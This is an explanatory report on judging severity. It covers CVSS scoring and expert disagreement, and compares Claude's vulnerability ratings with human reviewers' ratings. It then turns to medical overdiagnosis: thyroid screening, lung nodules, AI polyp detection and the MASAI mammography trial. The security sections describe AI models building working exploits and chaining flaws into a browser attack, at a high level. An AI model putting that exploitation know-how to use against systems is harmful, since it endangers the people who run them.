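| Integrity (I) | How much the attacker can alter | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |
| Availability (A) | How far the attacker can disrupt the service | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

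The US standards agency NIST sets out the calculation in NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*. When Scope is unchanged, it is:

D = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)

Impact = 6.42 × D

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Base score = Impact + Exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place.

If the impact is zero, the score is zero. When Scope is changed, the impact becomes 7.52(D − 0.029) − 3.25(D − 0.02)¹⁵, and the rater multiplies the final sum by 1.08 before applying the cap. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or more critical.

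Suppose an attacker can exploit a flaw over the network without special difficulty, an account or help from a user, and the impact on all three properties is high. Then D = 1 − 0.44³ = 0.915, and the impact is 6.42 × 0.915 = 5.87. The exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. The sum is 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8 and is rated critical. If the attacker needs local access to the machine, the first weight falls from 0.85 to 0.55, exploitability falls to 2.52, and the score falls to 8.4, which is rated high.

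The impact formula has diminishing returns. A network flaw that can only stop the service has D = 0.56 and still scores 7.5, which is high. But curl's maintainers would probably class such a crash as just a bug, so two raters could agree on every fact and still rate it very differently.

The constants in the formula come from curve fitting. Members of the committee that maintains CVSS took a set of real vulnerabilities, described each one with the eight metrics and assigned it a severity level. They then chose a range of scores for each level and looked for an equation that would put the vulnerabilities in the right ranges. Critics objected that neither theory nor data justified the result. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) tested the formula by having 12 of the committee's experts compare 66 combinations of metric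 values, which cover 90% of the vulnerabilities in the main US database. The formula's scores differed from the nearest scores consistent with the experts' combined opinion by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. The formula therefore summarizes its maintainers' opinions well, but the test used no data on the harm that flaws cause, so it could not show whether those opinions are right.

### How far experts agree

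FIRST intends CVSS scores not to depend on who assigns them. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* with 196 people who score vulnerabilities at work and had used CVSS for 6.5 years on average. Each participant rated four of eight written descriptions. The researchers chose common types of flaw and focused on three metrics that experienced users had told them cause arguments: Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope.

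One description covered an Adobe Acrobat flaw that is triggered when someone opens a malformed PDF. About 60% of participants called the attack local, which matches FIRST's published example, because the faulty code runs on the victim's computer. The other 40% called it a network attack because the PDF usually arrives over the internet. Another flaw let an attacker plant malicious code in a web page, where it would run in every visitor's browser. FIRST counts the visit as user interaction, but only 58% of participants did. Participants split roughly 60 to 40 on Scope regardless of the flaw, and the statistical measure of their agreement was close to what random answers would give.

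How much these disagreements matter depends on the flaw. With high impact on all three properties, low complexity and no privileges needed, the Acrobat flaw scores 7.8 as a local attack and 8.8 as a network attack, both rated high. For the web page flaw, the disagreements can change the rating. If it needs no privileges and has low impact on confidentiality and integrity and none on availability, it scores 5.4, 6.1 or 6.5, which are medium, or 7.2, which is high, depending on the answers about User Interaction and Scope.

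Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to how often participants chose the official answer, although an earlier study of students and professionals had found that accuracy rose with work experience. Participants who consulted FIRST's documents while scoring did better, but about 30% had never read them. The median assessment took five minutes. One participant admitted to arbitrarily choosing "physical" as the attack vector to get the low score that the problem seemed to deserve.

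Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same flaws again, and 68% changed at least one severity level. Each person had two chances to change, so the rate per rating was lower, with 51 of the 118 repeated ratings (43%) moving to a different level. If each rating had an independent 43% chance of moving, 1 − 0.57², or about 68%, of people would change at least one. Ratings went up 27 times and down 24 times, so there was no general drift towards severity or leniency. The researchers had deliberately picked flaws that caused disagreement. Half the repeated ratings concerned missing precautions, which arguably should not get a CVSS score, but excluding them hardly changes the result, since 25 of the other 59 ratings (42%) moved.

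Individual ratings are therefore noisy even when the same expert sees the same description twice. An organisation's final ratings are probably steadier, because participants said that an assessment involves ten people on average, and more than half said that colleagues always or often review their scores. The study provides little evidence about Attack Complexity, Privileges Required and the three damage metrics, which the researchers left aside because they depend heavily on context. Participants commented 67 times that they lacked the context to rate the damage. Someone who gets only a number cannot see which of these judgements were doubtful, so it is better to ask for the list of eight answers, which a non-expert can go through with the rater one by one.

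### Version 4, and why the base score does not measure risk

Version 4, which FIRST published in 2023, changes two of the metrics that divided Wunder's participants. It drops Scope, and raters now judge damage to the flawed system and to other systems separately. User Interaction now has two levels above "none": passive, for ordinary behaviour such as visiting a page, and active, for a deliberate step such as dismissing a warning. *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* also adds a metric, Attack Requirements, for conditions that must hold on the victim's system. Wunder and colleagues collected their data before version 4 existed, so their study can't show whether raters agree more when they use it.

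The other main change is that a score's name now shows which metrics it uses. A score from the base metrics alone is CVSS-B. Adding threat information, such as whether attackers are already using the flaw, makes it CVSS-BT. Adding information about the environment instead, meaning the particular organisation and how it uses the software, makes it CVSS-BE, and adding both makes it CVSS-BTE. The names are meant to stop people from treating a base score as the whole assessment. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) has a section explaining that the base score measures severity, not risk.

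Risk depends on how likely an attack is and how much the victim would lose. Both vary from place to place, but the base score is supposed to be the same everywhere. It describes "system-agnostic, worst-case severity", according to the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* from the CVSS SIG, the committee that maintains the system. A 9.8 flaw on a test computer with no network connection poses little risk to anyone. A crash that scores 7.5 could be a nuisance in a photo gallery but kill someone if it stops an infusion pump. Version 3.1 has no base metric for injury.

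Many organisations use only the base score. In Wunder's survey, 59% of participants used CVSS to decide what to fix first, but only 55% had ever used the optional scores at work. The calculation produces a complete score without them because it fills any gaps with default values.

A non-expert overseer can help by describing the environment in which the software is used, which the experts can't do. Rapid7 (2023), a security company, points out that only the organisation using the software can supply this information. For example, a hospital manager may not know whether a memory error is exploitable, but can find out which machines contain the faulty program, what those machines do, and how long the wards can manage without them.

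### Claude's ratings compared with people's

Anthropic's models rate the severity of each vulnerability they report, and people have rated many of the same flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) reported that contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its rating in 89% of cases. Anthropic's May results covered 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. Of these, 1,587 were real, and reviewers kept 1,094 of the real ones (about 69%) at high or critical.

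Two later comparisons use Anthropic's disclosure ledger, a public list of findings that the company has reported to maintainers or plans to report. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares Claude's ratings on the ledger with the maintainers' ratings. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. In November, Anthropic published a chart comparing Claude's ratings of 1,868 ledger findings with the outside firms' ratings.

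| When (2026) | Findings compared | Second rater | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 198 reports | Contractors | Same level for 89%, within one level for 98% |
| May | 1,587 real flaws that Claude rated high or critical | Mostly outside firms | 69% stayed high or critical |
| Late summer | Ledger findings with both ratings | Maintainers | High or critical: 91.5% according to Claude, 51.3% according to maintainers |
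| November | 1,868 ledger findings | Outside firms | Same level for 88%, within one level for 97.9% |

In the November chart, the firms kept 1,373 of the 1,430 ratings of high or critical (96%), compared with 69% in May. Better rating by newer models cannot be the main explanation, though it may have contributed. By May, reviewers had moved 493 real flaws from high or critical to a lower level. The November chart covers a longer period but contains only 57 such cases, so most of the 493 must be missing from it. The chart includes only findings on the ledger, and Anthropic gives priority to reporting high and critical findings. A finding is therefore less likely to reach the ledger, and so the chart, if a firm lowers its rating.

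The April sample was selective too. Another copy of the model filtered out minor problems in obscure situations, and Carlini and colleagues then sent the contractors the most severe findings first. Most of the flaws they discuss are memory errors, which are unusually easy to verify. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website, objected that outsiders still had no idea how often the model had flagged code that had no flaw. The agreement figure doesn't show this, because it covers only how reviewers rated the reports they examined.

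Exact agreement with the firms' ratings is more informative than agreement within one level. The firms rated only 55 of the 1,868 findings in the November chart as low. Someone who wrote "high" on every report without reading it would therefore have come within one level of the firms on 97.1% of them, close to Claude's 97.9%, but would have agreed exactly on only 65%, compared with Claude's 88%.

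But even the 88% is surprisingly high, given that Wunder's participants matched their own earlier ratings only 57% of the time. The firms had working reproducers and far more than five minutes, which should make ratings more stable. They may also have started from Claude's rating, which is on the report before the outside review begins. Anthropic does not mention hiding it. If the reviewers could see it, some of the agreement may reflect their reluctance to change a rating that looked reasonable.

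The May figure is limited in a different way because it covers only findings first rated high or critical. It therefore reflects ratings that were too high but not those that were too low. Even a rater with no general tendency to exaggerate would rate some findings too high. Those mistakes would be overrepresented among the high ratings, and a second opinion would lower them, so the rater would look worse on such a sample. A drop of 31% is too large to dismiss, but it does not by itself measure how much Claude exaggerates across all its findings. Anthropic nevertheless used the result to predict that the 6,202 findings then rated high or critical would yield nearly 3,900 flaws of that severity. The true number is probably lower because the most severe findings went to reviewers first.

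Garrity's comparison has the largest gap. Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The maintainers therefore kept between 47% and 56% of Claude's high and critical ratings. The share is 56% if they raised none of Claude's lower ratings to high or critical, and 47% if they raised all of them. Garrity does not report how many findings had both ratings, but the sample must be small, because the ledger listed only 202 fixed findings at the time and a maintainer's rating usually arrives with a published advisory.

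Anthropic says that maintainers often apply project-specific rules that Claude can't see when it rates a flaw, and that the outside firms take some of this context into account. That would explain why the firms tend to rate flaws lower than Claude does, and the maintainers lower still. Maintainers know how people use their software, but they are also overloaded, and rating a flaw low saves them work. Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, complained that the ledger gives no CVSS metrics, so readers can't tell whether a maintainer disagreed with Claude about the damage, the difficulty of the attack, or the meaning of "high". According to Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company's policy is generally to accept the maintainer's rating when the two disagree, with exceptions such as when there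 is credible evidence that attackers are already using the flaw.

When Claude has rated a reported flaw high or critical, the May figure is the best guide to what an outside expert would say, and Garrity's is a rough guide to what the maintainer would say. Critical ratings deserve extra caution. Even on the ledger, where disagreements are underrepresented, the firms confirmed only 170 of Claude's 302 critical ratings and lowered 110 to high.

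### Ratings that were too low

Stenberg writes that it is "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem in a report to curl. Automated tools are more likely to understate a flaw, because they often classify it by the first symptom they record. Google's syzbot, a fuzzer that continuously tests the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), has reported tens of thousands of bugs. If a bug makes the kernel print a warning or hang, it looks fairly harmless. But the report covers only what happened in that run, and the same bug might let an attacker overwrite memory under slightly different conditions.

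SyzScope, a system presented in 2022, re-examined syzbot bugs with low-risk labels. It started from each bug's recorded symptom and looked for other possible consequences using symbolic execution, which treats values an attacker might influence as unknowns and works out which program states they could lead to. According to *SoK*, a survey of kernel bug research by Bai, She and colleagues (2026), a large fraction of the bugs allowed high-risk outcomes, such as letting an attacker choose which code the kernel runs next. SyzScope therefore showed that these bugs were more severe than their labels indicated, but it could not put an upper limit on the severity of the rest.

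The survey describes related tools that look for other errors the same bug can cause, or work out how much an attacker could do with a particular kind of memory error. It also describes DiffCVSS, which recalculates severity for different versions of the kernel, because a flaw that is serious in one may be less serious in another.

Bai and colleagues also looked for underrated bugs in their own collection of 6,946 syzbot bugs that developers had fixed. About a quarter (26.5%) had harmless-looking symptoms. In 10.8% of those, or roughly 200 bugs, the fix changed code that protects memory. In one case, syzbot had reported only a warning from the kernel's networking code, but the fix showed that the kernel had been checking addresses against the wrong buffer and could have calculated a position outside the message it was handling. Such a change suggests danger but doesn't prove that an attacker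 could have used the bug. Since nearly nine in ten of the harmless-looking bugs had no such change in their fixes, low ratings based on symptoms are usually right, but the exceptions are too common to ignore and can't be distinguished from the others using the original report.

Claude's ratings contain the same kind of error. In the November chart, of the 438 findings that Claude had rated low or medium, the firms raised 38 to high or critical, including three that went from low to critical. The true rate is probably below this 9%, because the ledger over-represents findings that the firms consider serious.

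A low rating can also become outdated when attackers become more capable. Carlini and colleagues gave two models the same set of flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, all of which Mozilla had already fixed. Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. A severity rating based on what Opus 4.6 could do with those flaws would have been far too low.

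A flaw can become more severe when the code around it changes. Mythos Preview found a mistake in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, that programmers had introduced in 2003. It was harmless until 2010, when a reorganisation of the code turned it into a vulnerability. A rating of "just a bug" given in 2003 would have been correct until 2010 and wrong for the next sixteen years, and nobody would have had a reason to revisit it. The vulnerability was not critical, and Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to build a working attack on it.

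### How minor flaws combine

A serious attack often has several stages. The attacker may need to learn how a program has arranged its memory, then change something in that memory, and then escape the restricted area where the program runs. Operating systems and browsers have a separate defense against each stage. A flaw that defeats only one defense may deserve a low rating by itself, because the others still stop the attack, but several such flaws together can defeat them all. For example, Mythos Preview combined four vulnerabilities into one browser attack that got past the restrictions of both the browser and the operating system.

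Two flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, were almost harmless separately, but together they let anyone who could connect to a machine over the network crash it. The first was a missing check, which let the system accept an impossible value in a network message. This normally had no effect. The second was in code that would crash the system under conditions that no valid message could create, but the impossible value created them. The vulnerability had been there for 27 years. A reviewer who saw only one of the flaws could reasonably have called the missing check harmless or the crash unreachable.

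Checking every combination of flaws soon becomes impractical. Curl's maintainers classed 36 reports in the November batch as just bugs, and those alone form 630 pairs and 7,140 groups of three, without counting flaws in other software on the same machine. Two flaws are worse together only if one supplies a condition that the other needs, so most combinations don't matter and an expert can rule out many of them at a glance. Non-experts generally can't do this, but they can ask what each minor flaw would give an attacker and keep a list of the answers, so that whoever assesses the next finding can check it against the list. Fixing a real bug with no known security consequences also removes it from every future combination.

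### Why a serious curl flaw was not critical

Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a flaw in curl in September 2026. Its possible consequences were clear, and the rating depended on how hard they would be to cause. The flaw affected uploads over HTTP/2, a common web protocol. After an upload failed in a particular way, curl could keep using memory it had already released, which programmers call a use-after-free. A malicious server could exploit this to run its own code on the uploading computer. Stenberg calls it one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl in a long time.

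Even so, the team rated it high rather than critical, because an attack would succeed only if many conditions held at once. The victim has to upload something of roughly the right size to the attacker's server, and the server needs a valid certificate. The attacker has to know what type of processor the victim's copy of curl runs on. The program's memory also has to be laid out in a particular way, and the layout varies with the Linux distribution, the supporting libraries and the application that uses curl. The attacker's code has to fit in a very small space. The team considers these conditions extremely difficult to meet outside a laboratory and expects that most attempts would only crash the program.

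CVSS gives the same level, but more crudely. A network attack with high impact on all three properties scores 9.8 if its complexity is low and 8.1 if it is high. If the rater also counts the victim's upload as user interaction, the 8.1 drops to 7.5. Both high-complexity scores are in the "High" severity band. But Attack Complexity has only two values, so in version 3.1 a flaw with one awkward precondition gets the same weight as a flaw with six. The curl team could consider how many preconditions there were and how demanding each one was.

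Stenberg calls the chance of a successful attack "slim", but nobody measured it, and his description applies to an attacker who doesn't know the target computer's setup. An attacker targeting a particular company could find out which Linux distribution and application it uses and prepare for them, which would meet several of the conditions in advance. The need for an upload is harder to get around. Judging the memory conditions takes an expert, but a manager with no security training can ask the company's developers whether its software ever uploads files to servers that outsiders control.

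## Judging what an unexpected medical finding means for the patient

A biopsy can confirm that a lump is cancer, but it can't show what the cancer would have done if nobody had found it. The pathologist sees the cells only as they were on the day of the biopsy. Some malignant tumours grow so slowly that the patient dies of something else first, and a few stop growing or shrink without treatment. A correctly diagnosed cancer may therefore never harm the patient.

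A diagnosis is an overdiagnosis if the patient would die of something else before the lesion, left untreated, caused symptoms or death. Treatment cannot help that patient. Suppose a tumour would take ten years to cause symptoms or death if untreated. It is dangerous to a healthy woman of 50 but probably an overdiagnosis in a man of 88 with heart failure, even though the pathologist's report could be identical for both.

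Doctors can estimate L roughly from a patient's age and health. They can rarely estimate T for a particular tumour, and once a surgeon has removed it, nobody can find out what T would have been. Suppose two women are well twenty years after the same operation. One would have died without it and the other never needed it. Both may believe that it saved their lives, and nobody can tell from their medical records which of them is right.

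Population statistics show whether a screening programme is finding dangerous cancers or mostly harmless ones. When a programme finds dangerous cancers early enough to cure them, deaths from that cancer fall. Diagnoses rise at first and then drop back, because screening has already found cancers that would otherwise have been diagnosed in later years. When a programme mostly finds harmless cancers, diagnoses stay high for as long as screening continues, and deaths hardly change.

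### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

South Korea launched a national cancer screening programme in 1999. The programme did not cover the thyroid, a gland in the neck, but many people had it examined by ultrasound, which was cheap and widely available. The rate of thyroid cancer diagnoses in 2011 was 15 times the 1993 rate, according to *Nationwide cohort study on the epidemiology and survival outcomes of thyroid cancer*. Ahn, Kim and Welch (2014), in *Korea's thyroid-cancer "epidemic"*, found that deaths from thyroid cancer had not changed. Most of the additional tumours were very small.

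The treatment did a good deal of harm. Most people who have thyroid surgery need replacement hormones for life. Of more than 15,000 Koreans who had the operation, 11% had hypoparathyroidism, a hormone deficiency that lowers blood calcium, and 2% had a paralysed vocal cord, according to the paper's figures as quoted by Lumley (2014) in *What overdiagnosis looks like*. Welch told The ASCO Post that early detection can lead doctors to treat many more people for "something that was never going to bother them".

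*Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* found that diagnoses rose from 46.6 per 100,000 people in 2006 to 115.0 in 2012, then fell to 63.5 in 2015 after a public debate about overdiagnosis. Mortality did not fluctuate. The 45% fall in three years makes it unlikely that the earlier figures reflected a real increase in the disease that better treatment happened to cancel out. People with high incomes had more screening, more thyroid cancer and more surgical complications, while people with low incomes had higher mortality. For lung cancer and stroke, which the researchers included for comparison, people with high incomes had less disease and fewer deaths.

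Some evidence supports the other side. *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue* followed 434,228 patients and found that mortality was lowest in 2013, near the peak in diagnoses, and then rose significantly until 2018. Doctors may have started to overlook dangerous tumours along with the harmless ones, and the researchers call for more work on that possibility. But death rates among diagnosed patients can also rise simply because doctors diagnose fewer harmless tumours. If 10 of 1,000 patients die, and doctors then stop diagnosing 500 harmless tumours, the same 10 deaths occur among 500 patients, so the rate doubles even though nobody is worse off.

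These statistics don't show which people were overdiagnosed. A doctor in Seoul in 2012 could have known that most of the extra cancers were harmless, but could not have told whether a particular patient had one of them.

### What scans turn up, and how much of it is cancer

The Korean patients had chosen to have their thyroids examined. Many other findings are incidental, meaning unrelated to the reason for the scan, and how often they occur depends heavily on the type of scan. *Prevalence and outcomes of incidental imaging findings* (O’Sullivan, Muntinga and colleagues, 2018) combined 240 studies covering 627,073 patients. Incidental findings appeared in about 45% of chest CT scans, 38% of colon CT scans, 34% of heart MRI scans, and 22% of both brain and spine MRI scans. The rate was 2% for whole-body PET scans, which show how actively tissue uses sugar or another tracer.

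The chance that an unexpected finding is malignant depends on the organ. It was 42% for the breast, 28% for the ovary and thyroid, 17% for the colon, 11% for the prostate and 5% for the parotid, a salivary gland. For the brain and the adrenal gland it was well under 1%. A doctor can therefore reassure most patients with an adrenal lump, but should investigate an unexpected breast lesion urgently.

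These figures are rough. In 15 of the 20 analyses, the results of the underlying studies varied more than chance would explain, and only the adrenal estimate met the researchers' own standards for both quantity and consistency of evidence. One reason for the variation is that radiologists have no agreed definition of what is worth reporting. Even an accurate percentage would overstate the danger for some organs, because "malignant" describes the cells, and malignant cells don't always cause harm. O'Sullivan and colleagues point out that doctors often overdiagnose cancers of the breast and thyroid, two of the organs with the highest rates, so part of the 42% and the 28% may be cancers that would never have hurt anyone.

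Another review in the same collection followed findings on chest CT scans. Doctors judged that 917 of the findings (28%) needed further tests, and 19 (0.6%) were definitely malignant. That is about 48 findings to investigate for each confirmed cancer, and follow-up tests have their own risks and costs.

Estimates are much lower when they count only serious findings. *Potentially serious incidental findings on brain and body magnetic resonance imaging* left out findings unlikely to threaten lifespan, quality of life or major body functions, and its estimate for the brain was about a tenth of O'Sullivan's. According to the summary of the results in *The impact of reporting magnetic resonance imaging incidental findings*, 3.9% of adults without symptoms had a potentially serious finding across the brain and body, and 12.8% did when findings of uncertain seriousness were included. So for every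 person with a finding that looked serious, more than two others had one whose seriousness was unclear from the scan.

How thoroughly a scan is searched also affects how much a finding is likely to matter. *The UK Biobank imaging enhancement of 100,000 participants* describes a comparison of two ways of checking scans from the first 1,000 imaging volunteers in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Radiologists who systematically reviewed every image flagged potentially serious findings in 179 people. The radiographers who operated the scanners flagged only 18, by noting whatever struck them during the session, but a higher proportion of those turned out to be serious. An AI system that examines every image, as the radiologists did, can be expected to find more, but the average finding will probably matter less.

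### A rule for small lung nodules

Lung nodules are among the most common incidental findings on chest scans. Most are scars or other harmless spots, but a few are early cancers. The Fleischner Society, an international group of chest imaging specialists, issued guidelines in 2017 that turn the judgement into a rule. *Incidental pulmonary findings on CT in daily practice* gives the thresholds for a single solid nodule:

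| Average diameter | Patient at low risk | Patient at high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 mm | No routine follow-up | Optional CT at 12 months |
| 6 to 8 mm | CT at 6–12 months, then consider another at 18–24 months | CT at 6–12 months, then another at 18–24 months |
| Over 8 mm | Consider CT at 3 months, PET/CT or a tissue sample | Consider CT at 3 months, PET/CT or a tissue sample |

Doctors use a nodule's size to estimate the probability that it is cancerous. About 1% of nodules under 6 mm are malignant, and 1–2% of those between 6 and 8 mm, according to *Biomarkers for Lung Nodule Risk Stratification*. The society set the 6 mm threshold where the estimated risk reaches 1%. Repeat scans then measure growth, the closest a doctor can get to observing T without waiting for symptoms.

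A 52-year-old woman who has never smoked has a chest CT after a car accident. She has no injuries, but an AI system marks a spot in her lower right lung. A radiologist confirms that it is a solid nodule with smooth edges, 6 mm long and 4 mm wide. The guideline uses the average of the two diameters, which is 5 mm, so she needs no routine follow-up because her risk is low. If someone had used only the longer diameter, she would have had another scan within a year. If she had been a heavy smoker, a scan at 12 months would have been optional. Irregular edges or a position in the upper lung could also have justified one.

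The American College of Chest Physicians, which sets its lowest threshold at 4 mm, would instead have her return for a CT at 12 months even without risk factors, according to the comparison in *Pulmonary nodules*. The two organisations agree that the nodule exists and is very unlikely to be cancer, but they differ over how small a risk is worth another scan. Of 1,000 people with nodules like hers, perhaps ten have cancer, and the Fleischner Society accepts that doctors may find those cancers later than they could have.

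A person without medical training can apply the table once a radiologist has supplied the nodule's size, density and shape, but it is harder to know whether the table applies at all. *Lung nodule detection and potential impact on guideline-based management* tested three commercial AI systems. The Fleischner guidelines covered only 26% to 28% of the actionable nodules each system found, mostly because the other patients already had cancer or were outside the age range. Of the nodules the guidelines covered, 11% to 22% needed no follow-up or only an optional scan.

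### AI and small polyps

Early detection has saved many people from bowel cancer, which usually develops from adenomas, a type of polyp that grows on the bowel lining. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and can remove polyps on the spot. According to *Application of Artificial Intelligence in the Detection and Differentiation of Colon Polyps*, the National Polyp Study showed in 1993 that removing adenomas makes bowel cancer less common, and many later studies have confirmed this. Doctors may miss 20–30% of adenomas, and patients of doctors who find more of them have fewer cancers afterwards and are less likely to die of the disease. So there was good reason to expect that software that finds missed polyps would save lives.

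The software marks possible polyps on the camera's video as the doctor works. Researchers have tested it in 44 randomised trials with more than 30,000 patients. *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*, by Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues, reports that doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of patients with the software and 36.7% without it. In a smaller set of trials, the software cut the share of adenomas that doctors missed from 35% to 16%.

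The additional adenomas were mostly small, though. The adenomas most likely to turn into cancer are the "advanced" ones, which are at least 10 mm across or have more worrying cells. The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy rose from 0.65 to 0.87, but the average number of advanced adenomas rose only from 0.12 to 0.13, and the confidence interval for that rise included zero. Only about one in 22 of the extra adenomas was advanced, compared with nearly one in five of those doctors found unaided. The results were a little more favourable on a broader measure, the share of patients with an advanced adenoma or an advanced serrated lesion (a flat type of polyp that is easy to miss), which rose from 11.5% to 12.7%. Doctors also found polyps with no potential to become cancer in more patients, 34.0% instead of 28.8%.

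A newer trial had similar results. Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, tested the software with 1,356 people in hospitals where doctors already found many adenomas. Detection improved significantly only in an exploratory subgroup, people who had tested positive for blood in their stool. The gain came from the smallest adenomas and led to more frequent check-ups.

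None of the 44 trials measured how many people later got cancer or died of it. Researchers therefore simulated ten years in the lives of 100,000 people aged 60 to 69. These are their estimates for every 10,000 people who have a colonoscopy:

| Outcome within 10 years | Without AI | With AI | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancers | 82 | 71 | 11 fewer (35 fewer to 17 more) |
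| Deaths from bowel cancer | 15 | 13 | 2 fewer (10 fewer to 18 more) |
| People needing follow-up colonoscopies | 2,645 | 3,280 | 635 more (582 more to 688 more) |

By the central estimates, about 58 extra people need follow-up for each cancer prevented. The extra follow-up is nearly certain, but the benefit could be zero.

The model predicts cancers from the adenoma detection rate, using the observed link between doctors' rates and their patients' later cancers. It also makes the doubtful assumption that this link holds when software raises the rate. Doctors with high rates may find more polyps of every size, or do other things better. If the software mainly adds tiny adenomas, the same increase in the rate may prevent fewer cancers. On the other hand, small adenomas usually take many years to become dangerous, so a ten-year simulation could miss some of the benefit of removing them.

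Three expert panels reviewed this evidence within a few months of each other and reached different conclusions. Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues (2025) advised against routine use in a BMJ guideline, *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy*. The American Gastroenterological Association declined to recommend for or against it in *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy*, citing very low certainty about long-term outcomes. Bretthauer and colleagues, writing for the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy, recommended it for screening and check-ups after a panel vote of 13 to 6. The BMJ and European panels both called their recommendations weak.

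The European and BMJ panels mainly disagreed about what patients would want. The BMJ group had found no studies of how patients feel about this technology, so both panels had to guess. One concluded that most well-informed patients would decline the software, and the other that most would accept it. Larry Kim, a gastroenterologist who was not involved in the American guideline, told GI & Hepatology News, in an article that The Hospitalist (2025) also carried, that "when evidence for benefit is uncertain, underlying values are critical". Differences in expertise do not explain the split very well. Shahnaz Sultan, who led the American panel, is also an author of the BMJ guideline. It may have made a difference, though, that the European panel consisted of colonoscopy specialists while the BMJ's included three patients and seven experts in research methods.

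A patient can't check the simulation, but is at least as qualified as the panels to decide whether a small and uncertain chance of avoiding cancer is worth a greater chance of repeat colonoscopies. To make that decision, the patient needs to be told both the 11 and the 635, because someone who hears only that AI finds more adenomas has no reason to refuse it.

A committee of NICE, the body that advises Britain's National Health Service on treatments, has since allowed five detection tools to be used during four years of evidence collection, according to NICE's *New AI tools could help save lives by spotting warning signs*. But NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026) permits only research use of software that judges what kind of polyp the doctor has found.

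### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast screening has better evidence, because researchers followed the women after their scans. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that mammography is the only screening test shown to reduce deaths from breast cancer. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could take over part of the double reading normal in European programmes.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in south-west Sweden to have their scans read by two radiologists, as is standard, or with AI support. The AI system scored each scan from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read the scans that scored below 10, and two read those that scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more, but radiologists made every decision about whom to call back. The system placed about 1% of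 scans in its highest-risk group, and radiologists called back only 39% of the women in that group.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and that were found before the next round or within two years. The interval cancer counts below are calculated from the published rates.

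| | AI support | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| In situ cancers | 68 | 45 |
| Invasive cancers | 270 | 217 |
| Cancers at stage 2 or above | 73 | 76 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

AI support led to 76 more cancer diagnoses, an increase of 29%, with practically the same number of false alarms and 44% fewer readings. Whether the women benefited depends on which cancers these were. In situ cancers have not spread into the surrounding tissue, and the low-grade ones often never do. The AI group had 21 more cases of the main in situ type, ductal carcinoma in situ, with 12 more high-grade cancers, nine more intermediate-grade ones and no more low-grade ones. It also had 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with six in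 the other group. Hernström and colleagues concluded that AI contributes to the early detection of cancers that matter.

The invasive cancers are less reassuring than that summary makes them sound. Of the 53 additional ones, 33 were grade I, meaning their cells look most like normal tissue and they tend to grow slowest. Some women with these cancers will have benefited from early treatment, but slow-growing cancers are also the most likely to be overdiagnosed. Both groups had about the same number of cancers at stage 2 or above, so the additional detections were almost all early-stage. In the first round of screening, successful early detection and overdiagnosis would both produce this pattern.

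Interval cancers help to show whether the extra cancers found by screening are harmful or harmless. Most interval cancers are found because a woman notices a lump or another symptom, so a cancer that would never cause symptoms is very unlikely to become one. Finding more harmless cancers therefore raises the detection rate but does not change the interval cancer rate. If the interval cancer rate falls, screening must have caught some cancers that would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years.

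In the trial, the interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with double reading, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The true effect could therefore be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers had decided beforehand to count AI support as no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase, which they did. This is good evidence that AI can replace nearly half of the readings without missing many more cancers. There were also fewer interval cancers larger than 20 mm with AI support (38 compared with 48) and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes (43 compared with 59). That pattern is encouraging, but the trial doesn't establish that AI support prevents interval cancers.

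Gommers and colleagues also report that AI support significantly raised sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%. Sensitivity here is

cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers).

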